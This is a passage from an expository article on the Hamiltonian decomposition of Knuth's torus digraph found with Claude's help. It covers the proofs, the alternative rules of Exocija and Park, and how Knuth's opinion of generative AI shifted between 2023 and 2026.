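Cycle 1 has the simplest return map. In layer 0 it always bumps j. In each of the m−2 middle layers it bumps i, which lowers i by 2 modulo m. In layer m−1 it bumps k, unless i has become 0, when it bumps j a second time. That happens exactly when the trip began with i = 2. The return map is therefore

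- (i,j) → (i−2, j+1) if i ≠ 2;
- (2,j) → (0, j+2).

When m is odd, repeatedly subtracting 2 takes i through all m residues before any of them repeats. During those m trips, j rises by 1 each time and by one extra when i = 2, for a total of m+1, which is 1 modulo m. So after m trips the route is back at its original i with j one higher. At m = 5, for example, it goes

(0,0) → (3,1) → (1,2) → (4,3) → (2,4) → (0,1).

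The route can return to its starting pair only after a multiple of m trips, because i is back at its starting value only then. Each block of m trips raises j by 1, so j first returns to its starting value after m blocks. The loop therefore has m² pairs, and cycle 1 is Hamiltonian.

Without the extra bump at i = 2, j would rise by exactly m in m trips, and the route would close after visiting only m of the m² pairs. Every rule that depends only on the layer fails this way. The single exception in the last layer, at i = 0, prevents this failure.

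Park gives a general test for return maps in which one coordinate moves by a fixed step (the clock) and the other moves by an amount that depends only on the first coordinate (the carry). Such a map is a single loop exactly when the clock step and the total carry over one full turn of the clock are both units modulo m. In cycle 1 the clock step is −2 and the total carry is 1, so the map is a single loop exactly when m is odd.

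For m = 3, the layer-0 vertices of cycle 1 come in the order 000, 111, 222, 012, 120, 201, 021, 102, 210.

### Cycle 2

For cycle 2, it helps to follow the pairs with one fixed j. If j ≠ m−1, the route from (i,j) bumps i in layer 0, bumps k in the middle layers as long as the new i is not m−1, and bumps i again in layer m−1. A trip through the layers therefore usually raises i by 2 and leaves j unchanged.

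The exception is when i starts at m−2. The first bump raises i to m−1, and the route then bumps j in all m−2 middle layers, which lowers j by 2. The last bump takes i from m−1 to 0. So (m−2, j) leads to (0, j−2).

When j = m−1, the route bumps k in layer 0, so i rises by only 1 during the trip. The exception is now a trip that starts with i = m−1. The route then bumps j in all the middle layers, as before, and finishes by bumping i to 0, so (m−1, m−1) leads to (0, m−3).

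Suppose the route has just arrived at (0,j). There are two cases.

- If j ≠ m−1, then i goes 0, 2, 4 and so on up to m−1. The next step of 2 leads from m−1 to 1, and i continues 1, 3, 5 and so on up to m−2. The route has then visited every i, and it moves on to (0, j−2). This works because m is odd, so that m−1 is even and the steps of 2 lead over from the even values to the odd ones.
- If j = m−1, then i goes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m−1. The route has again visited every i, and it moves on to (0, m−3), which is also (0, j−2).

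For each value of j, the route enters at i = 0, visits all m pairs with that j, and then moves to j−2. Because m is odd, repeatedly subtracting 2 takes j through all its values before any repeats. The loop therefore contains all m² pairs, and cycle 2 is Hamiltonian. At m = 5, j takes its values in the order 4, 2, 0, 3, 1. The route visits i in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 when j = 4, and in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 for every other j.

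For m = 3, the layer-0 vertices of cycle 2 come in the order 000, 201, 102, 012, 210, 111, 021, 120, 222.

### Why m must be odd

All three proofs depend on 2 being a unit modulo m, and cycle 2 uses this fact twice. The 2 comes from the two special layers, 0 and m−1, which leave m−2 middle layers. A cycle that bumps the same coordinate in every middle layer lowers it by 2 modulo m. In cycle 2, the usual step of i is also 2, because the route bumps i once in each special layer.

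When m is even, adding or subtracting 2 never turns an even number into an odd one, and each of the three cycles falls apart. At m = 4, cycle 0 contains the closed loop

000 → 001 → 011 → 021 → 022 → 023 → 033 → 003 → 000,

which has eight vertices instead of 64. It meets layer 0 only at 000 and 022, where j is 0 and 2. To leave i = 0 the route would have to reach j = 3, and steps of −2 from an even j never get there.

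Following the return maps at m = 4 to the end gives ten loops in place of the three that a decomposition needs:

| Cycle | Number of loops | Vertices in each loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8, 56 |
| 1 | 3 | 16, 16, 32 |
| 2 | 5 | 8, 8, 8, 16, 24 |

When m is even, the cycles fail to different degrees. For every even m from 4 upwards, cycle 0 has just two loops, and the smaller one has m²/2 vertices. At m = 100 that is 5,000 of the million vertices, so cycle 0 comes close to working. Cycle 2 always splits into m+1 loops, because for each j other than m−1 the odd values of i form a closed loop. Cycle 1 splits into m/2 + 1 loops when m is a multiple of 4, and m/2 + 2 otherwise.

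This failure concerns only Claude's rule. Decompositions exist for even m. Stappers had already found examples up to m = 16, and different rules settled the even case in March 2026.

### Knuth's own proof

Knuth proves that cycle 0 is Hamiltonian by following its vertices directly, without defining a return map. Because i changes only when s = 0 and j = m−1, all the vertices with the same i come one after another along the cycle. He then only needs to show that each of these runs contains m² vertices.

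The run with i = 0 begins at 0(m−1)2, the vertex with j = m−1 and k = 2. The route has just come from layer 0, where i and j were both m−1, and this fixes the value of k. From there the route bumps j until it reaches layer m−1, bumps k once and arrives in layer 0 at 0(m−3)3. Knuth then shows that k rises by 2 between one visit to layer 0 and the next. At m = 5 the route meets layer 0 at

023, 000, 032, 014, 041.

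The last digit goes 3, 0, 2, 4, 1, rising by 2 modulo m each time. Since m is odd, k takes every value, and the run ends at 0(m−1)1 after all m² vertices with i = 0. This step matches the change of −2 in the return map because the coordinates in layer 0 add up to a multiple of m, so when i is fixed, raising k by 2 means lowering j by 2.

Knuth handles the runs for 0 < i < m−1 and for i = m−1 the same way, by listing the vertices where each run meets layer 0. j decreases by 1 from each visit to the next in the middle runs and increases by 1 in the last run.

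Knuth's appendix covers cycles 1 and 2 much more briefly. It gives the bumping rules and then the order in which each cycle visits the vertices of layer 0. For cycle 1 he lists them in m groups, each with i running through 0, −2, −4 and so on to 2. For cycle 2 he lists the m vertices with a given j and notes that those with j−2 come next. These lists are essentially the return maps, although he leaves most of the bump counting to the reader.

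The early versions contain a few misprints. The appendix of the 6 March text gives the middle layers of cycle 1 as 0 < s < m+1. Read literally, this includes layer m−1, so cycle 1 would bump i everywhere outside layer 0. Its return map would then be (i,j) → (i−1, j+1), and the cycle would split into m loops. The text also gives separate instructions for layer m−1, so a careful reader can spot the error. Knuth had corrected the condition to 0 < s < m−1 by 16 March.

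The 16 March text still has one slip in the proof for cycle 0. It gives the last vertex of a middle run as i(m−i)(1−i), where the second coordinate should be m−1. Knuth's intent is clear because the successor he names on the same line, (i+1)(m−1)(1−i), is correct. Neither slip affects the construction or the argument.

### Tests, written proof and formal proof

The claim that Claude's rule works for every odd m has three kinds of support, and they differ in strength.

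Stappers first tested the rule for all 50 odd values of m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. The graphs have about 13.5 million vertices in total, and the three cycles take about 40 million steps to cover them. If the checking program was correct, these tests prove that the rule works for those values of m, but not for larger ones such as m = 103.

A rule could pass every test for odd m from 3 to 101 and still fail at a larger m. Suppose a return map moved a coordinate by 103 on every trip. Since 103 is prime, it is a unit modulo every m tested, so the coordinate would take all its values in each test. At m = 103, the step would be 0 and the coordinate would never move. Ruling out this kind of failure in Claude's rule requires the return maps or an equivalent argument. The steps that matter in the rule are 1 and 2, forwards or backwards, whatever the size of m.

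Knuth had put his written proof online by 2 March, including the appendix on cycles 1 and 2. The proof applies to his simplified version of the rule, while Stappers tested Claude's original program. This difference doesn't matter for the mathematical question, because the proof shows that a decomposition exists for every odd m and gives a rule that produces it.

Readers can overlook errors in a proof written for people. The misprint m+1, for example, stayed in the text through at least two versions. A formal proof guards against this because its author writes every definition and step in a language that a computer can check. The program Lean then accepts or rejects the proof line by line. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops it.

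Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, translated Knuth's proof into Lean and posted the result online on 4 March 2026, four days after the date on Knuth's note. Knuth learned of it from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and mentioned it in the 6 March version of his note. He wrote that he was glad to have the check "because I've been getting more errorprone lately".

Lean cannot decide whether a formal statement expresses what people meant to ask. Someone has to read the definitions and compare them with the original problem. For Knuth's problem this is a short task, as a separate formal statement in Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, illustrates. It describes a Hamiltonian cycle as a permutation of the vertices, a function that sends each vertex to the next one on the route, with three conditions:

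- the step from each vertex to the next follows an arc of the graph;
- the permutation consists of a single cycle;
- the permutation moves every vertex.

Lean's mathematical library also counts a permutation as a cycle if it rotates some of the vertices and leaves the others where they are. The last condition explicitly excludes these permutations. For m > 1, the first condition already excludes them, because no arc of Knuth's graph leads from a vertex to itself. The statement then defines a decomposition as three permutations that meet these conditions, with every arc of the graph belonging to exactly one of them. A reader who accepts these few lines as a fair version of Knuth's question can leave the case-by-case checking of a proof to Lean.

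## How many such rules exist, and the simplest one

After proving that Claude's rule works for every odd m, Knuth found that 760 rules of the same kind do. His version of 2 March 2026 already included this count, and within days a correspondent sent him one of the 760 that is simpler than Claude's.

### Stretching a small cycle

Claude's rule depends only on whether the coordinates i and j and the layer s are each 0, m−1 or something in between, which makes 27 combinations however large m is. When m = 3, the only value in between is 1, so each combination belongs to exactly one vertex.

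This allows a cycle at m = 3 to serve as a set of instructions for larger graphs. Take a vertex IJK of a larger graph, in layer S. Its bump comes from the small cycle as follows:

1. Replace I with 0 if it is 0, with 2 if it is m−1, and with 1 otherwise. Do the same with J and S. Call the results i, j and s.
2. Find the vertex ijk of the small graph that has these values. Its last coordinate must be k = (s−i−j) mod 3.
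3. Bump whichever coordinate the small cycle bumps at ijk.

In Knuth's example, m = 5 and the vertex is 301. I = 3 becomes 1, J = 0 stays 0, and S = 4 becomes 2, so k = 1 and the vertex to look up is 101. Claude's cycle 0 bumps j at 101, so its stretched version bumps j at 301 and goes to 311. The procedure computes k from i, j and s instead of compressing K directly. Vertex 111 at m = 5 therefore corresponds to 112 in the small graph, because it lies in a middle layer, which gives s = 1, and 112 is the vertex with i = j = s = 1.

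Knuth calls a Hamiltonian cycle at m = 3 generalizable if this procedure turns it into a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd m. All three of Claude's cycles are generalizable, but most cycles are not. His counterexample is the cycle that comes first in numerical order. It starts at 000 and bumps i only three times, at the end of each line of this table:

| First vertex | Bumps, in order | Vertex where it bumps i |
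|---|---|---|
| 000 | k, k, j, k, k, j, k, k, i | 020 |
| 120 | j, k, j, j, k, j, j, k, i | 110 |
| 210 | k, k, j, k, k, j, k, k, i | 200 |

When extended to m = 5, the route from 000 returns there after 75 steps instead of 125. It visits all 25 vertices with i = 0 and all 25 with i = 4, but only ten with i = 1, five with i = 2 and ten with i = 3.

The problem arises at vertex 110, the only place where the small cycle moves from i = 1 to i = 2. This vertex has j = 1, which stands for j = 1, 2 and 3 when m = 5, so the stretched rule bumps i at three vertices with i = 1: 112, 121 and 130. But only one arc enters from i = 0, because the small cycle makes that move at 020, where j = 2 stands for the single value 4. Of the 25 arcs that start at vertices with i = 1, three lead to i = 2 and 22 stay at i = 1. With the one arc that enters, 23 arcs lead to these 25 vertices, so the stretched cycle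 misses at least two of them.

### From cycles to decompositions

The graph has 12 Hamiltonian cycles at m = 2 and 11,502 at m = 3. Knuth found that 1,012 of the m = 3 cycles remain Hamiltonian when generalized to m = 5, and that 996 of those also work at m = 7. He states that these 996 work for every odd m.

A decomposition needs three cycles that together use every arc once. Finding all such triples is an exact cover problem. Knuth, in *Dancing Links*, defines this as the task of choosing rows from a matrix of 0s and 1s so that the chosen rows contain exactly one 1 in each column. One of his examples has six rows and seven columns:

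| Row | Columns that contain a 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 7 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 7 |

Rows 1, 4 and 5 form a solution. A program can find every solution by trial and error. It picks a column and tries each row with a 1 there. For each row it tries, it deletes the columns that row covers and every other row with a 1 in any of those columns, then repeats these steps on the smaller matrix. If some column has no rows left, the program goes back and tries another row.

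For the torus at m = 3, the matrix has 81 columns, one for each arc, and 11,502 rows, one for each Hamiltonian cycle. Every row contains 27 ones, so a solution consists of three rows. There are 4,554 solutions. Each is an unordered set of three cycles, which can be numbered 0, 1 and 2 in six ways, so 27,324 of the roughly 10²¹ direction rules at m = 3 are valid. When Knuth allowed only the 996 generalizable cycles as rows, 760 of the 4,554 solutions remained, about one in six.

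This share is surprisingly large, because fewer than 9 percent of the cycles are generalizable. If each of the three cycles in a decomposition were independently generalizable at that rate, only about three of the 4,554 decompositions would qualify. The cycles are not independent, partly because they share the three arcs into each vertex. If two stretched cycles each enter every vertex once, one incoming arc per vertex remains for the third, so it also enters every vertex once, although it may still break into short loops.

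Knuth connects these counts to larger m with a theorem about "Claude-like" decompositions, whose rules depend only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m−1 or neither. Such a decomposition is valid for all odd m > 1 exactly when each of its three cycles at m = 3 is generalizable.

The theorem holds because, for any odd m, the three cycles of a Claude-like rule are the stretched versions of its cycles at m = 3. If all three are generalizable, they are Hamiltonian for every odd m. Together they also use every arc once, as the cycles of any direction rule do. If one is not generalizable, its stretched version is not Hamiltonian for some odd m, so the rule gives no Hamiltonian decomposition for that m. The theorem therefore reduces a question about infinitely many graphs to choosing three cycles from a finite list.

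The counts, unlike the theorem, require a computer. The 11,502 cycles, the tests at m = 5 and m = 7, and the two exact cover searches are finite calculations that other people could repeat. The total of 760 also depends on the step from m = 7 to every odd m, which needs a proof that Knuth's note does not include. This gap doesn't affect Claude's rule, which has its own proof.

If Claude's searches at m = 3 picked evenly among the 4,554 possibilities, each result had about a one in six chance of working for every odd m when extended by Knuth's method. Suitable small examples were therefore fairly common. The harder step was seeing how to extend one, which Claude managed only in explorations 30 and 31. Knuth writes that Claude happened to find one solution out of hundreds "by deducing where to look".

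Other rules besides the 760 also work for odd m. A Claude-like rule may use i and j but not k, so renaming the coordinates can produce a valid rule outside the class. Renaming at m = 3 and then stretching is riskier, because the procedure then compresses a different pair of coordinates. Knuth was surprised to find that 136 of the 760 remain generalizable after replacing ijk with jki. None remains generalizable under both this rotation and the rotation to kij.

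### Exocija's rule

Knuth wondered whether some of the 760 were "nicer" than Claude's. He examined several and saw differences in how they behaved, but found none that he preferred. Then an anonymous correspondent who used the name "Exocija" sent him this rule:

| Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | i | k | j |
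| 0 < s < m−1 | none | i | j | k |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | j ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

The rule does not depend on i. In the middle layers it is the obvious rule, in which each cycle steps only along its own coordinate, and all the exceptions are in layers 0 and m−1. At m = 101 the obvious rule therefore applies at 98 percent of the vertices. Claude's rule has a similar share of such vertices, but identifying them requires the value of i in every middle layer.

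Knuth thinks Exocija's rule is probably the simplest possible one to compute, though perhaps not the simplest to prove. It is number 369 on his list of 760, and he says he would have found it himself if he had looked carefully through the whole list. On 6 March Exocija told Knuth that he had found the proof by pasting text back and forth between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth does not report how Exocija found the rule itself.

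The proof appears in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*. Like the proof of Claude's rule above, it uses return maps on the pairs (i, j). Let [P] be 1 if the statement P holds and 0 otherwise, and let −1 stand for m−1, since the two are equal modulo m.

- **Cycle 0** bumps i in layer 0, unless j = −1, when it bumps k. It bumps i in all m−2 middle layers, which lowers i by 2, and bumps j in the last layer. The return map takes (i, j) to (i−2+[j≠−1], j+1).
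- **Cycle 1** bumps k in layer 0, unless j = −1, when it bumps i. The middle layers lower j by 2. In the last layer the cycle bumps i if j has become 0, which happens when the trip began with j = 2, and otherwise bumps k. The return map takes (i, j) to (i+[j=−1]+[j=2], j−2).
- **Cycle 2** bumps j in layer 0 and k in the middle layers. In the last layer it bumps i unless j has become 0, which happens when the trip began with j = −1. The return map takes (i, j) to (i+[j≠−1], j+1).

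Park's clock-and-carry test applies to all three maps, with j as the clock and the change in i as the carry. Each map is therefore a single loop exactly when its clock step and total carry are both units modulo m.

For cycle 0 the clock step is 1. Over a full turn, i falls by 2 on each of m trips and gains 1 on all but one of them, for a total of −2m + (m−1), which is −1 modulo m. Cycle 2 also has clock step 1, and its total carry is m−1, again −1 modulo m. Since 1 and −1 are units modulo every m, neither cycle requires m to be odd.

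Cycle 1 has clock step −2. Its carry is 1 at j = −1 and 1 at j = 2, for a total of 2. Both numbers are units only when m is odd. At m = 5, starting from (0,0), the return map gives

(0,0) → (0,3) → (0,1) → (0,4) → (1,2) → (2,0).

After five trips, j is back at 0 and i has risen by 2. Each further set of five trips adds 2 to i again, taking it to 4, 1, 3 and finally 0, by which time the route has visited all 25 pairs. When m = 3, −1 and 2 are the same value, so the two carries happen on the same trip and i rises by 2 at once.

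The full vertices show where the carries come from. In the trip from (0,4) to (1,2), cycle 1 visits

041 → 141 → 101 → 111 → 121 → 122.

It bumps i immediately because j = 4 = m−1. The next trip begins with j = 2, and the bump of i comes at the end:

122 → 123 → 133 → 143 → 103 → 203.

Cycles 0 and 2 have the same return map after a change of coordinates. With x = i+j for cycle 0 and x = i−j for cycle 2, x stays fixed while j runs from 0 to m−1, and drops by 1 each time j wraps around. Knuth doubted that this rule has the simplest proof, but its return maps are easier to handle than those of Claude's rule. A single test settles all three cycles, and only one of them depends on m being odd, whereas all three cycles of Claude's rule do.

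### Park's five exchanges

Exocija's rule is on a list that Knuth compiled by searching. Park, working independently in March 2026, found a similar rule by modifying the obvious one in five steps. Each step exchanges the outgoing arcs of two of the three cycles at a chosen set of vertices. Park calls this a Kempe swap, after a classical technique for recolouring graphs.

Two cycles can safely exchange their arcs from a chosen set of vertices if both sets of arcs lead to the same set of vertices. Each vertex then still has one incoming arc from each cycle, so no route merges with itself. Exchanging arcs across a whole layer is always safe, because each cycle's arcs from one layer reach every vertex in the next.

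Some smaller sets meet it too. For example, at m = 3, the vertices of layer 0 with k = 0 are 000, 120 and 210. Under the obvious rule, cycle 0 bumps i at these vertices and goes to 100, 220 and 010, while cycle 1 bumps j and goes to 010, 100 and 220. Both cycles reach the same three vertices, so they can exchange these arcs.

Park makes these exchanges, in order:

1. cycles 0 and 1, at the vertices of layer 0 with k = 0;
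2. cycles 0 and 2, throughout layer 0;
3. cycles 0 and 1, throughout layer 0;
4. cycles 0 and 1, at the vertices of layer 1 with k = 0;
5. cycles 0 and 2, throughout layer 1.

The result differs from the obvious rule only in layers 0 and 1:

| Layer | Condition | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = 0 | i | k | j |
| s = 0 | k ≠ 0 | j | k | i |
| s = 1 | k = 0 | k | i | j |
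| s = 1 | k ≠ 0 | k | j | i |
| all others | none | i | j | k |

The five exchanges guarantee that no cycle merges with itself, for odd and even m alike. They do not guarantee that each cycle is a single loop, so Park computes the return maps as well. With i and k as the two coordinates, they take (i, k) to

- (i−2+[k=0], k+1) for cycle 0;
- (i+[k=−1], k+1) for cycle 1;
- (i+2−2[k=0], k−2) for cycle 2.

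The clock is now k. The clock-and-carry test depends on these numbers, with the carries reduced modulo m:

| Cycle | Exocija: clock step | Exocija: total carry | Park: clock step | Park: total carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

In both rules, two cycles are Hamiltonian for every m ≥ 3 and the remaining one needs m to be odd.

Park's rule is also Claude-like after a change of names. Lowering every i by 1 moves layers 0 and 1 to layers m−1 and 0, and swapping j and k turns the condition k = 0 into j = 0. The rule then depends only on s and j and treats only the values 0 and m−1 specially, so it must be one of the 760. No change of names turns it into Exocija's rule, because for even m Exocija's faulty cycle splits into two loops, while Park proves that his splits into m+2.

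## Knuth's opinion of generative AI, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, three years before he proved that Claude's rule works, Knuth tested a language model with twenty questions and decided to leave the subject to other people. On his Stanford web page, he posted the questions, the unedited answers, his comments on each, and part of his correspondence with Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica (Knuth, 2023). The page is the fullest record of the opinions that Knuth wrote in 2026 he would have to revise.

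### Twenty questions for ChatGPT

Knuth thought of the questions in April 2023 while cycling home, and asked a graduate student to put them to ChatGPT. The student used the free version, because OpenAI's newer model GPT-4 was behind a paywall. Knuth was interested in the form of the answers rather than the answers themselves, so he chose questions that call for very different skills and included a trap in several.

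His first impression was of the prose, which he thought "way better than 99% of copy that people actually write". He called the responses extremely impressive and sometimes astonishing. Several of his comments combine admiration with a failing grade:

| Request | ChatGPT's answer | Knuth's comment |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence of five-letter words only | "Silly jokes told with mirth bring mirthful grins." | Five words out of eight, which is better than most people can do |
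| A sonnet that is also a haiku | Twelve lines of verse about merging the two forms | Neither a sonnet nor a haiku, but most lines scan beautifully |
| An essay without the word "the" | An essay about language | The first paragraph is fine and the others break the rule |
| Will the NASDAQ rise on Saturday? | Stock markets are difficult to predict | Bad, because the market is closed on Saturdays |
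| "Why did you say that?" | An explanation of the previous answer | A clear pass, because ChatGPT had to work out what "you" and "that" meant |

The answers that troubled him most were wrong in ways that few readers would notice. He asked how many chapters there are in *The Haj*, a novel by Leon Uris. ChatGPT replied that it has 51 chapters and an epilogue, in three parts of 18, 17 and 16 chapters, and gave each part a title. The numbers add up, but the novel has a prelude, 77 chapters and no epilogue. Knuth thought it almost impossible for anyone who didn't know the book to doubt the answer, because its confident tone made the invented details believable. (His own correction contains a slip. He says the book has four parts and then lists five.)

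Knuth also asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]. Binomial coefficients count the ways to choose some items from a larger set, and mathematicians extend them to negative numbers. ChatGPT answered that Mathematica incorrectly returns 0, but Knuth explains that 0 is the correct value and that Mathematica returned 1. When he asked what Winston Churchill thought of Alan Turing, ChatGPT quoted a letter from Churchill to the War Cabinet that Knuth believes never existed. He had just read in the *Washington Post* that ChatGPT had falsely accused a real law professor of sexual harassment and cited an article that did not exist. He wrote, "How does one train an AI to make up such convincing lies?"

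One of Knuth's questions to ChatGPT was a version of one his father had put to Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA in 1968. His father was about to travel to Japan and asked where and when the sun would be directly overhead there. ELIZA responded, "Why do you ask?" ChatGPT named the city of Kagoshima and gave a latitude and a time, but Knuth admitted that he didn't remember enough physics to check the answer. A correspondent, Peter Weigel, pointed out that the sun is never directly overhead north of the Tropic of Cancer, at 23.5 degrees, and that Kagoshima is well north of it. Even at noon at midsummer, a metre-long vertical stick there casts a shadow of about 14 centimetres.

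Knuth ended his letter to Wolfram by saying he would leave such research to others and spend his time on "concepts that are authentic and trustworthy". He also praised a column by the AI critic Gary Marcus for describing the "terrifying consequences" of the technology. In a postscript, he asked Wolfram to reply only about binomial coefficients, since he had already spent too much time on ChatGPT. He wrote that the topic was too important to ignore completely, "but it's emphatically not for me".

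Within a month Knuth had another example. In the Wolfram language, 16^^2b stands for the hexadecimal number 2b, which is 43 in decimal. Knuth asked Wolfram whether a function could use the ^^ operator to convert any such string, and joked that perhaps he should have asked ChatGPT. Wolfram replied with a built-in function that does the conversion without ^^. Later that day Wolfram gave the question to GPT-4, which produced a one-line program that does use ^^. Knuth called this the best possible answer, assuming that Wolfram was not playing games with him. He was especially struck that GPT-4 had recognised the language, since his question did not name it.

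Knuth's opinion in 2023 was already mixed. He admired the writing and, in May, a piece of code. But he objected that ChatGPT invented facts and that some of its answers showed only a surface understanding of the words.

### Little comment in 2024 and 2025

Knuth seems to have published very little about AI in the next two years. A profile in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2025) covers his views on ChatGPT, but it retells the 2023 experiment, and its quotation about the quality of the writing closely follows his comment from that year. It also misreports the request for a sentence of five-letter words as a request for a sentence of "exactly five letters". More usefully, the profile reports that Knuth's many honours made him uneasy, because people might take his opinions as more authoritative than they are.

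The 2025 edition of his *Recent News* page has one item about generative AI. For his 87th birthday, a correspondent sent him a "delightful" picture of "dancing lynx", a pun on dancing links, the technique Knuth uses to solve exact cover problems. His Christmas lecture that December was about knight's tours.

At the start of 2026, several weeks before Stappers gave Claude the torus problem, Knuth already seemed to expect AI to handle a puzzle. Looking ahead to his 88th birthday on his *Recent News* page for that year, he announced that he would cover the four extra keys on his Bösendorfer piano, leaving the standard 88, and added that "AI" could explain this.

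### The note of February 2026

*Claude's Cycles* opens with "Shock! Shock!" Soon afterwards, Knuth writes, half-jokingly, that "one of these days" he will have to revise his opinions about "generative AI", though he never lists those opinions. He is more definite in the next sentence, where he calls it a joy to learn that his conjecture has a nice solution and to celebrate "this dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

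In the body of the note, Knuth calls Claude's plan of attack "quite admirable", follows its explorations much as he might follow a colleague's work, and writes "hooray" when the final program succeeds. He also says that Claude deduced where to look. In 2023, by contrast, he described one of ChatGPT's answers as an example of "surface-only understanding of buzzwords" and referred to the whole task as "how to fake it".

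Knuth also reports the session's failures before concluding that it was "definitely an impressive success story". He adds that the spirit of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is probably proud to have his name associated with such advances, and ends with "Hats off to Claude!"

Knuth dated the note 28 February and revised it on 2, 6 and 16 March and on 14 April. The March revisions left these opinions alone and changed a good deal around them:

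- **2 March.** This version has five pages and three references. The even case is still open, and the note ends with the salute to Claude, followed by the appendix. Two lines of the printed C program lack a closing bracket, so it would not compile as it stands.
- **6 March.** The brackets are in place, and the note has grown to six pages and twelve references. Knuth adds news from five correspondents, including solutions for even m, and a farewell headed "Over And Out".
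- **16 March.** Knuth corrects some small errors and removes Exocija's real name, which he had printed ten days earlier.

In the additions of 6 March, Knuth describes a proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro wrote for the even case as beautifully formatted and "apparently flawless". He also thinks that the method of Keston Aquino-Michaels, who had two models share their data, may have significant implications for how people tackle new problems.

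In the farewell, Knuth asks readers not to write to him with further thoughts on the subject and to work with like-minded researchers instead. He explains that he must return to his book, which will soon contain stories that he is "much more qualified to write than stories about LLMs" ("much better qualified" in the 16 March version). The farewell closely resembles his 2023 postscript to Wolfram. Both times, Knuth wrote at length about a language model, found it fascinating, and then asked people to stop writing to him about it so that he could get on with his work.

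### How much of his opinion changed

Knuth's opinion changed most clearly on what language models can do. He now credits one with creative problem solving, so he can no longer think that such models have only a surface understanding of every subject, though he never withdraws that earlier remark. He announced the note on his news page under the heading "“AI” greatly surprised me for the first time". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with 2023, when he called some of ChatGPT's answers astonishing. He probably means a different kind of surprise, because ChatGPT had written well about questions whose answers he knew or could look up, whereas Claude solved a problem that he had been unable to solve for several weeks.

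In the note, Knuth does not return to his complaint about convincing falsehoods or to the social consequences he had called terrifying. The torus problem could hardly have tested the complaint about falsehoods. People who haven't read a novel can miss a false claim about it, but a false rule for the torus would probably have failed within seconds when Stappers ran the program, and Knuth's proof then removed any remaining doubt. The result shows that a model can produce something new and correct when people have a reliable way to check it, but it provides little evidence of how far to trust a model when they don't.

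Knuth changed his estimate of the models' ability because of one result in his own field, which he had checked himself. He did not withdraw his other objections, so it would be an exaggeration to say that he recanted.

Knuth's habit of putting "AI" in quotation marks is an unreliable sign of his opinion. He used the quotation marks in 2026 even when praising the technology, and often omitted them in 2023, when he was more critical.

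### Further surprises and too many error reports

Knuth remained interested in generative AI after asking to be left out of the loop. In May 2026 *Recent News* reported "three more 'AI' surprises", which were improvements to *Signed Skeletons*, a note Knuth had written in 2020 in memory of the mathematician John H. Conway. GPT-5.4 had found the improvements with coaching from Stappers and Tomas Rokicki.

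He also announced progress on a problem that went back to Edsger Dijkstra's 1974 work on self-stabilizing systems, which are networks of processors that return to correct behaviour from any starting state. In a 1985 seminar, Knuth and his students had tried to make Dijkstra's methods work with fewer states per processor. This proved the toughest of the fifty or so problems he set in that seminar over the years. In March 2026 Aquino-Michaels found exact solutions for up to six processors and improved the known bounds for up to ten. Knuth credits a combination of automated solvers, Lean's mathematical library, language models working as research agents, and far more computing power than anyone had in 1985.

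Knuth's friend Soojin Nam then used Claude to help find a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program Knuth had put online around 2001 as an especially instructive example of how to generate combinatorial patterns. Nam told him how to fix it, and Knuth reported this with evident good humour, writing that he believed the program now worked correctly at last.

By late November, language models had made Knuth's readers so productive that reports of such discoveries were arriving faster than he could read them. *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026) announced that he would not look at any error reports submitted after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. He had welcomed such reports for more than fifty years, and he pays a reward for errors in *The Art of Computer Programming*. A random sample indicated that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones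 from other people. Knuth insists on verifying everything himself, and the time he has for this is now "less than zero". He does not complain that the models invent errors. His news page still carries an older appeal for readers to check hundreds of difficult details in his exercises, in which he worries that nobody has been motivated enough to do it.

A week later he made AI the subject of his annual Christmas lecture, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". The post *Donald Knuth, Near The End* (hiblick, 2026) confirms that he gave it on 3 December. The abstract in Stanford University's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026) describes the new tools as "unthinkable five years ago and unreliable a year ago" but now "amazingly helpful". If the wording is Knuth's, it is the closest he has come to stating his revised opinion. It is also consistent with his 2023 criticism,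 since it implies that the tools became reliable only during 2026.

It is less clear whether Knuth uses these models himself. In 2023 a student typed Knuth's questions into ChatGPT, and Wolfram consulted GPT-4. Stappers ran the session on the torus problem and, with Rokicki, coached GPT-5.4 in the spring. Nam used Claude on SPIDERS. Stanford University promised a lecture based on Knuth's "own experiences" in writing new material and revising the existing volumes. That could mean he now prompts the models himself, or works with what other people bring him from their own use of the models.

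## The even case, March 2026

Claude's rule answered Knuth's question only for odd m. Nobody had a general rule for even m on 28 February, the date of the first version of Knuth's note. By 6 March two people had each sent him one, and Park, working independently, finished a third that month. At least two of these three rules are far longer than any of the rules for odd m. Park proved that the most natural ways of adapting an odd rule cannot work, which largely explains the extra length.

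### One loop too many

Of the rules for odd m, Exocija's comes closest to working for even m, because cycles 0 and 2 stay Hamiltonian and only cycle 1 requires m to be odd. In *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, the return map of cycle 1 lowers j by 2 on each trip and raises i by 1 if the trip began with j = 2 or j = m−1.

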